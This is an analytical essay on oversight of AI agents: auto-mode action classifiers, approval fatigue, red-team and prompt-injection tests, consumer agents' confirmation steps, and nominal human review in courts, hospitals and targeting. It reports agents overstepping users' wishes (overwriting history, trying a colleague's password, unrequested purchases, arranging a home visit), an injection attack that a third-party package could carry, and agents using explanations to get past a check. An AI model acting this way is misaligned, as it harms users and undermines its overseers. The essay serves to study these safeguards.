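In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic took the difference as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

It is plausible that users approve commands without paying attention, but a high approval rate can't show it. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the actions it checks. That is a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, and boredom can't explain it, because the reviewer is software. The comparison with approval rates for plans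 is also uneven, because people reject plans that are unhelpful or miss the point, as well as dangerous ones. Measuring attention would require knowing how many of the approved commands the user should have refused.

Users' settings are better evidence that prompts protect less than they seem to. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or another language, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. One configuration file pre-approved the command that starts another copy of Codex with its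 restrictions off.

Some users have good reasons to turn off approval prompts, such as working on an isolated machine, but the prompts then can't stop any action, however attentive the user is.

### How the automated check works

The second AI model that screens actions in auto mode is called a classifier. Anthropic describes these steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later.
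2. The classifier gives a quick yes or no on the remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check blocks an action, the classifier considers it again, reasoning step by step before it decides.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

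The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get past the check, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed.

The second check makes auto mode block fewer harmless actions, but it also lets through more actions that go beyond what the user wanted. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the quick check alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%, or about nine cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set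 of proposed code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite shared history.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in an environment Anthropic set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

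The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which lets readers work out the full comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring the testers' approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped few additional commands. The testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

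The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points. Those who had answered at least 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the testers had nothing to lose. Someone may reasonably let a command wipe a practice project, but would probably take more care with her own work. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual. To match auto mode, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands as they did. The lack of personal stake could explain part of that gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The laboratory study in which people missed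 most of the rare road hazards supports the same conclusion.

Anthropic also sells auto mode, the product that performed best in the study. Auto mode lets Claude work longer without stopping, and the company advertises that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason to repeat the study independently, although using an outside vendor and hiding the purpose of the test made the result harder to steer.

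The 89% means little without the rate of false alarms, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate in the earlier test suggests that auto mode does not block indiscriminately, although that test used different data and an earlier version. The choice of commands matters too, because the planted ones were "clearly dangerous", and a maker can anticipate that sort of danger with general rules. Users have the greatest advantage over software when a command is dangerous only because it isn't what they wanted.

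### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database.

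Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had a lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran a million sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the auto-mode ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse overall. Auto mode would be worse whenever the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates, which could equally well favour auto mode.

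Users also choose their mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer manual approval because the work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. If the model used as the grader resembles the classifier, it may make the same mistakes about the user's consent and count an action as requested when auto mode wrongly allowed it. Real sessions avoid the experiment's artificial setting, but this comparison is much less controlled and supports Anthropic's conclusion only weakly.

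### Attacks and ambiguous requests

Anthropic paid two outside companies to attack auto mode. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not simply have fitted its changes to the test.

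Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Against an OpenAI model in Codex's equivalent mode, 5.83% succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode, so the models' own resistance explains much more of the Claude result than the automated check does.

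Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted in a blog post that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He described an attack that might get through, in which a third-party package's instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests. The step would look routine, but the program that fetches the files could steal the user's data.

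*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed a far larger share of risky actions than Anthropic had reported for real use.

### Better supervision or automated checks

If users approve prompts by reflex, an agent's maker can try to make them better supervisors or give the routine checks to software. The first approach means asking less often and about things the user can judge.

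The simplest way to reduce approval prompts is to give the agent a sandbox, a safe area where it can work without asking. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of its Codex documentation, advises users who see too many routine requests to "fix the boundary first", for example by letting the agent write to a scratch folder they want it to use. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode.

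Anthropic's experiment suggests that fewer prompts would help, but not nearly enough. Fatigue could explain why the testers' detection rate fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed 83% of the dangerous commands early on, when they had answered few prompts. Some testers may not have understood what the commands would do. Trębacz and colleagues mention both lack of expertise and fatigue as reasons people approve commands they shouldn't.

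Reviewing plans makes better use of what the user knows. She may not recognise a dangerous shell command, but she can tell whether the agent has understood what she wants, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. However, she approves the plan before the agent meets any obstacles. A plan to fix a login error would not mention the colleague's password that the agent later finds and tries, so the agent's actions still need a separate check.

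OpenAI and Anthropic both chose software to review agents' actions. Of the 720 Codex actions that required leaving the sandbox, the automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that sessions with automated review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

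The trade-off resembles that of a more reliable car with a less attentive driver. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more of them got through than under manual approval. Longer unattended runs may well lead to more attempts per session, but an eightfold increase for the same amount of work seems unlikely. However, a conscientious reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous commands would be worse off with auto mode even if the agent attempted no more of them. Anthropic wrote that for people who carefully approve every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

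Bainbridge's objection applies here too, because automation leaves the person with the few decisions the software could not settle. Those decisions may be easier to take seriously, though, because a user who gets three prompts, all for actions a reviewer has already refused, doesn't have to find one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones. Anthropic's testers faced the opposite situation, so the experiment can't show how well people would judge these few prompts.

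Software reviewers also have weaknesses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system does not guarantee security. They report that testers have misled it into approving commands, and that it does not check what happens inside the sandbox or protect against a model that hides its intentions. For routine commands, the evidence still favours software over habitual clicking. Willison prefers to limit the data and tools an agent can reach, which would reduce the damage from a mistaken approval by either a person or a classifier.

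### Auto mode beyond coding

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Administrators of large organisations would get an email before the change reached them. In Claude Code, auto mode is now the built-in default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A downloaded project can't turn it on through its own settings files, so a stranger's code can't set how closely Claude Code checks the agent.

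Anthropic's safety figures all come from Claude Code and may not carry over to other kinds of work. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, which is why auto mode allows edits inside the project without a check. An email cannot be taken back after the customer has read it. Judging a message also depends on facts that may not appear in the conversation, such as whether two colleagues are on good terms.

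Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. People caught little in the experiment, but a person who sets out to check one important change is in a better position than a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. Auto mode shows no prompt for an action that the classifier considers safe, so the user has to recognise that a task is high-stakes and switch to manual approval before starting it. The classifier is meant never to approve one kind of action, sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

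### Watch mode and confirmations

OpenAI tried checking that the user was present. Its browsing agent Operator, released in early 2025, stopped working on highly sensitive sites such as banks unless the user actively supervised the browser window, according to a journalist's account in the NZ Herald. ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator that July, had a similar "watch mode" for critical tasks such as sending email, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*.

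Watch mode is the closest that AI agents have come to driver monitoring. Unlike a car, a browser can stop safely at any moment, but watch mode has the same weakness as driver monitoring, since a person can keep a window open without following what happens in it. It also removes much of the reason for having an agent, because someone who must watch every step of writing an email gains little by delegating it.

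OpenAI also designed Operator to ask the user for confirmation at key steps. OpenAI's *Operator system card* says the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily they could be reversed. Users had to approve buying shoes but not searching for them. Users have far less to do under this system than when they must watch the agent, provided that it recognises the key steps. In the journalist's case, Operator bought eggs without asking. OpenAI admitted that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

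ChatGPT agent is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page. A cloud browser replaces it for web tasks, running on OpenAI's computers and continuing to work after users close their own browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes confirmations before payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse, but does not mention a watch mode. Users can let ChatGPT visit any website without asking, although OpenAI advises against it. That permission does not cover consequential actions on the site.

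Newer consumer agents also work while their users are away. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, and its *dots のご紹介* (2026) describes them as always-on agents with their own cloud computers. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that they reached subscribers on the $20 plan on 2 December. Meta launched a rival agent, Muse, also in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions and keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do. A separate program, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. xAI's Grok Bot also has an automated review of each action, on by default.

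These products now ask for different things before they spend money or take other important steps.

| Agent | Before a purchase | Before other actions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Asks for confirmation in the chat | Asks before steps that are hard to reverse |
| Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Shows the seller, items, total and card, then requires a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan | Asks for access to further tools as tasks require them |
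| Muse | Asks for a separate approval each time, even if the user has saved the shop and payment method | Asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email |
| Grok Bot | Uses a saved card without a separate approval each time | Runs most actions after an automated review and asks about the rest |

The details for ChatGPT Wallet come from OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), those for Muse's purchases from GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), and those for Grok Bot from xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. xAI tells users who want to approve every payment not to save a card. If a user doesn't answer Grok Bot's approval request for background work within 30 minutes, the request expires and the action does not go ahead.

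ChatGPT Wallet reduces the risk of another unrequested purchase like the box of eggs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never has the real card details, and every payment requires a security check. A payment through Wallet therefore doesn't depend on the model asking for approval. Unlike a click, a fingerprint proves who approved the purchase, but it is no better than a click at proving that the user read the total.

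Shoppers may still do better than Anthropic's testers, because most people can judge whether they want a pair of shoes at a given price, and far fewer can judge a shell command. Purchases are also less frequent than commands in a coding session, so users are less likely to approve them out of habit. That could change if agents start buying the weekly groceries item by item. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reported from the launch that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

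Standing permissions cause a different problem, because the user approves a kind of action before knowing what each instance will involve. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees (2026) found his agent's early requests for access natural and not annoying, but each one he granted widened what the agent could reach later. In *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, Paul (2026) reported for Reuters that Meta had launched its agent, Muse, despite internal concerns that it mismanaged its access. Sheasha (2026), a Meta vice-president, acknowledges in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent "can and will still make mistakes".

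Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, had allowed Muse to reply to messages on Facebook Marketplace. In late September, he says, it arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard from his building without his knowledge. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb was out, though Muse's reply had suggested he was home, and that the buyer left after about 20 minutes. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited, but his permission covered replies, which included both answers about the keyboard's condition and invitations to his home. An approval prompt triggered by a reply's consequences, such as committing him to a time and place, would have distinguished the two.

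## Supervision in name only in law, medicine and war

Professionals who use AI usually have to approve the result. A lawyer signs a court filing, a doctor signs a report on a scan and an officer authorises a strike. Supervision is nominal when the person who approves the result is formally responsible for it but does not check it.

Nominal supervision differs from complacency, which is a state of attention. A complacent driver may still mean to watch the road, while if an employer allows only ten seconds per decision, even an alert reviewer can end up supervising in name only. Nominal supervision also differs from delegation, which is an open decision to let a system act by itself. When a programmer switches an agent to auto mode, he delegates the routine approvals, and his colleagues can see that and add other safeguards. When supervision is nominal, clients, patients and commanders still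 rely on a check that nobody makes.

### Tests for real supervision

A signature looks the same whether or not anyone checked, so an organisation needs other evidence. Four conditions are worth testing.

| Condition | Question to ask | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | How long does a proper check take, and how long does the reviewer get? | Approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the evidence |
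| Independent information | Can the reviewer compare the output with a source other than the tool? | She sees only the tool's own summary |
| Competence to disagree | Does she have the knowledge and authority to reject the output? | She must justify a rejection to her superiors, but never an approval |
| A record of disagreements | Does anyone log rejections and the reasons for them? | Nobody knows how often reviewers reject anything |

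The time test is mostly arithmetic. If a tool proposes 300 items a day and a proper check takes 20 minutes, the organisation needs 100 hours of reviewing a day, or 13 people on eight-hour shifts. With only two reviewers, each item gets about three minutes.

A record of disagreements needs more interpretation, because reviewers of a very good tool should rarely reject anything, as with Claude Code's permission prompts. The organisation has to compare the record with an estimate of the tool's error rate. If a tool is wrong one time in ten and a reviewer has approved 200 items in a row, she has almost certainly missed errors, because the chance that all 200 were correct is less than one in a billion.

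The EU's duty of human oversight directly covers the third condition by requiring deployers to choose supervisors with competence, training and authority. But meeting all four conditions only makes checking possible, and a lawyer with the time, the knowledge and a law library may still not look anything up.

### Invented citations in court

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about material that AI had made up. He had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that his database mainly covers cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented content, typically a citation to a nonexistent case. It therefore leaves out any invention that nobody noticed.

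New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, which was less than eight weeks old. He credits most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The decline might also reflect more careful lawyers, or judges who no longer write about every incident. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped write, so the counts can't show how often lawyers fail to check.

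Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). They are responsible for what they file but may not know how to look up a precedent, so they fail the test of competence. Lawyers are trained to do this, so their cases are better examples of supervision in name only.

The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Charlotin summarises what happened:

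1. Avianca, an airline, asked the court to dismiss a personal injury claim. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents against this, explaining later that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.
2. They filed a document citing at least six decisions that did not exist, complete with invented quotations.
3. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, they stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written the copies too, and these contained more false citations.
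4. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared falsely on a decision.

The third step shows why independent information matters. When asked to verify their sources, the lawyers produced material from the same tool whose output was in doubt. Castel described their conduct after the challenge as "acts of conscious avoidance", so he did not treat it as a lapse of attention.

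Experienced government lawyers have made similar errors. guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a report in the Guardian that a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in England. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, she may not have chosen to use an AI tool for research.

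### What courts have done, and why warnings failed

Courts have mostly punished the person who signed the filing. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) describes a judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as Law360 reports in *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. People without lawyers can lose their case as well as money, as in an early case in Maine where the court dismissed a complaint and made the person who filed it pay legal fees.

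Some courts have also changed their rules. One state now requires filings to include a verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This makes the duty harder to overlook, but a lawyer who signs a filing without reading it can also sign the verification without checking the citations.

ChatGPT has carried a warning since its launch that it can make mistakes. The same warning appears beside real and invented citations, so it gives a lawyer no reason to doubt any particular case. The invented cases in *Mata* also looked authentic, with plausible names, quotations and references to other decisions.

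News coverage of *Mata* was a far more vivid warning, and it did not stop the problem either. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison suspected that the story would spread widely enough to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). Lawyers who have seen the warning know they should check citations, but it doesn't give them the time to do so, and a lawyer whose last 20 citations were real may expect the next to be real too.

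Lawyers cannot avoid the problem by buying a specialist product, either. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures may be out of date, given how much the models have improved.

Software that looks up every citation in a database of court records is a more reliable remedy than another warning. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers free tools for this. But a case can exist without supporting what the lawyer wrote about it, and someone has to read the decision to catch that error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which opponents complained of invented quotations and legal propositions in a brief. The lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying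 its citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

### Stroke software that flags scans

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. Hospitals use software that analyses brain scans and alerts doctors to possible blockages, so that a specialist can read those scans first. Viz.ai and RapidAI are among the companies that make it, according to Fierce Biotech. The software sorts the queue of scans but does not make a diagnosis or remove any scans.

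In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wrote to health care providers because information from "real-world use" suggested that some might not know the intended use of software that flags possible blockages in large brain arteries. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), stressed that the software cannot rule out a blockage. A scan without an alert may still show one, and some products don't examine every artery. The letter warned of missed diagnoses, injury and death but gave no count of errors or injured patients.

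Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a blocked artery, and its software flags 90 of those. The effect of the ten misses depends on how doctors use the software. If they use it for triage, they still read those ten scans, though later than they should. If they treat an unflagged scan as clear, they may give those ten patients the wrong care.

The FDA's letter suggests that users misunderstand what the software does, which is closer to mode confusion than to knowingly failing to check. Time pressure probably contributes too. The radiologist Vivek Bansal, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, said any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient with little time. In either case, a doctor is still formally responsible for a scan that nobody has read yet.

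### Experiments with wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 tested whether doctors catch an AI model's errors. The 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ordinary references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

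| | Advice without planted errors (22 physicians) | Errors planted in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The trial's report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the difference in reasoning scores. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on each of those cases would be about twice the overall average, or 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

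The report attributes the difference to automation bias, but the comparison group received good advice from ChatGPT, which may have raised its scores. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from wrong advice making physicians worse than they would have been alone. In another study, of 223 health professionals, incorrect AI advice did lower accuracy below the baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

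An earlier experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested whether experience protects people. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
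|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the image and the training to read it, so they met the conditions of independent information and competence. Yet most of their ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions may also have come with the harder images, and errors were more frequent than a hospital would probably accept. The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones on images with wrong suggestions, which supports assigning review to senior staff, though that does not solve the problem.

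One trial in real clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes on patients who had used an AI chatbot before their appointment with notes on patients who had not. Software could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the AI's assessments. But this analysis did not test how doctors would respond to a seriously wrong one.

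### The FDA's criterion of independent review

Under American law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decision instead of directing it. Fourth, the maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

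The guidance recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended use and patients, the data the software needs, how the developers built and tested it, and the test results. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. A doctor can then notice, for example, that the software made a recommendation without using a recent blood test.

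The FDA also says that software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble may be exempt, but the FDA would still regulate one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined when a decision is "time-critical". Stroke software remains a regulated device under any definition, because it analyses images.

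This criterion covers what the maker designed and intended, not whether a busy doctor reads the explanation. Even if she does, it may not help her. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A maker would therefore do better to link a recommendation to the test result behind it than to add a persuasive paragraph.

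### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation into Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. One source said that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male, according to the extract published by Longreads (2024). He said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp". According to the investigation, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence.

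According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and its list at one point included as many as 37,000 people. The sources said intelligence officers knew it was only 90% accurate. If that means one person in ten on the list was not a militant, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have missed most of these mistakes, because civilian men would pass the check. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours.

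The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that they told the Guardian Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, the IDF said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions.

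The sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. But those accounts and the IDF's reply could both be accurate, because the reply describes what analysts are required to do and the sources described what happened in practice. Records of how long each approval took and how often officers rejected a target would help settle the question, but outsiders don't have them.

If the army did waive detailed checks, its commanders delegated part of the decision to the software while officers continued to sign off. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried reviews probably had several causes, including automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. More training for individual officers would do little to reduce that pressure.

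### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps staff find and choose targets.

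Pentagon investigators blamed poor intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI for an attack on an Iranian primary school, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays American reporting. The site had once been a military facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and an American analyst noted the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

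Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. The staff may have believed the software was doing a check that Palantir had never promised. Even a careful reviewer who looked only at the main database could have missed the error, so the case fails the test of independent information.

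US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and later settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams could have worked in parallel, and some may have prepared targets long before, so the pace doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. AI Directory reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, a US commander in the war, said a human makes the final decision on any strike. His statement doesn't establish what that person checked. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's exact role remained unresolved.

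### What US policy requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have training in what a system can and can't do. The system's data sources must be open to audit, and its controls must show clearly which actions it will perform. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons both before development and before the armed forces receive them.

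The directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official description of "appropriate" as "a flexible term". Some flexibility makes sense, since a crew under missile attack has little time to deliberate. The directive doesn't require the senior approvals for certain supervised weapons that defend against such urgent attacks. The FDA, by contrast, keeps software for time-critical decisions under regulation.

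The directive's scope is a larger gap, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that proposes targets for people to strike with other weapons appears to fall outside the directive, although the law of war still applies to the strike. The rules concentrate on machines that can select and attack targets themselves, but the reported problem in Gaza and Minab was how people used a recommendation.

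### Could the makers have known?

Tesla had a record of George McGee's repeated inattention before his crash. The makers of professional tools often have less to go on.

| Case | What the maker could observe | What it could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in *Mata* | Requests for precedents and for copies of the decisions | Whether the lawyers looked the cases up elsewhere |
| Stroke software | Which scans it flagged | Whether a doctor had read the others before deciding on treatment |
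| Lavender | The army ran the system itself, so it could have timed every approval | What an officer considered in those seconds |
| Maven | Not publicly established | Probably any checks made outside the software |

OpenAI could technically see the *Mata* conversation, but reading lawyers' chats to find careless lawyers would threaten their clients' confidentiality. It also did not need to read them, because a company can predict that people will ask a chatbot for precedents and can have the software look up each one before showing it. The makers of stroke software could likewise predict that a tired doctor might treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear. To confirm that doctors do this, they would need hospital records showing when doctors read each scan and when they decided on treatment.

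The Israeli army was best placed to see how the tool was supervised, because it both operated the tool and employed the supervisors. It could have used a log of approval times to check whether its officers really approved targets in 20 seconds. Palantir's position is less clear, because a supplier's contract may restrict what a military customer does with its product but doesn't give the supplier access to classified work. Even without seeing any targets, though, Palantir could have asked Central Command's staff what they expected Maven to flag.

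An approval log can show that a check was too short, but a long pause doesn't prove that anyone was reading. Planted errors give stronger evidence. A hospital could slip old scans with known blockages into the unflagged queue and count how many its doctors catch. An army could plant errors in target files during an exercise. The organisation that employs the reviewers would have to run such tests, because only it can make sure that a missed error never reaches a patient or a missile crew.

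## What the deployer of an AI model can enforce

A company that offers an AI model rarely employs the people meant to supervise it. The company can forbid unsupervised use in its terms, but to enforce the ban it must see how people use the model, tell supervised use from unsupervised use, and be able to act when someone breaks the rule. Ford can do some version of all three in the Mach-E, where a camera tracks the driver's gaze, software estimates whether the driver is attentive, and the car can slow down. An AI deployer may be able to do all three or none, depending mostly on where the model runs.

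### Where the model runs

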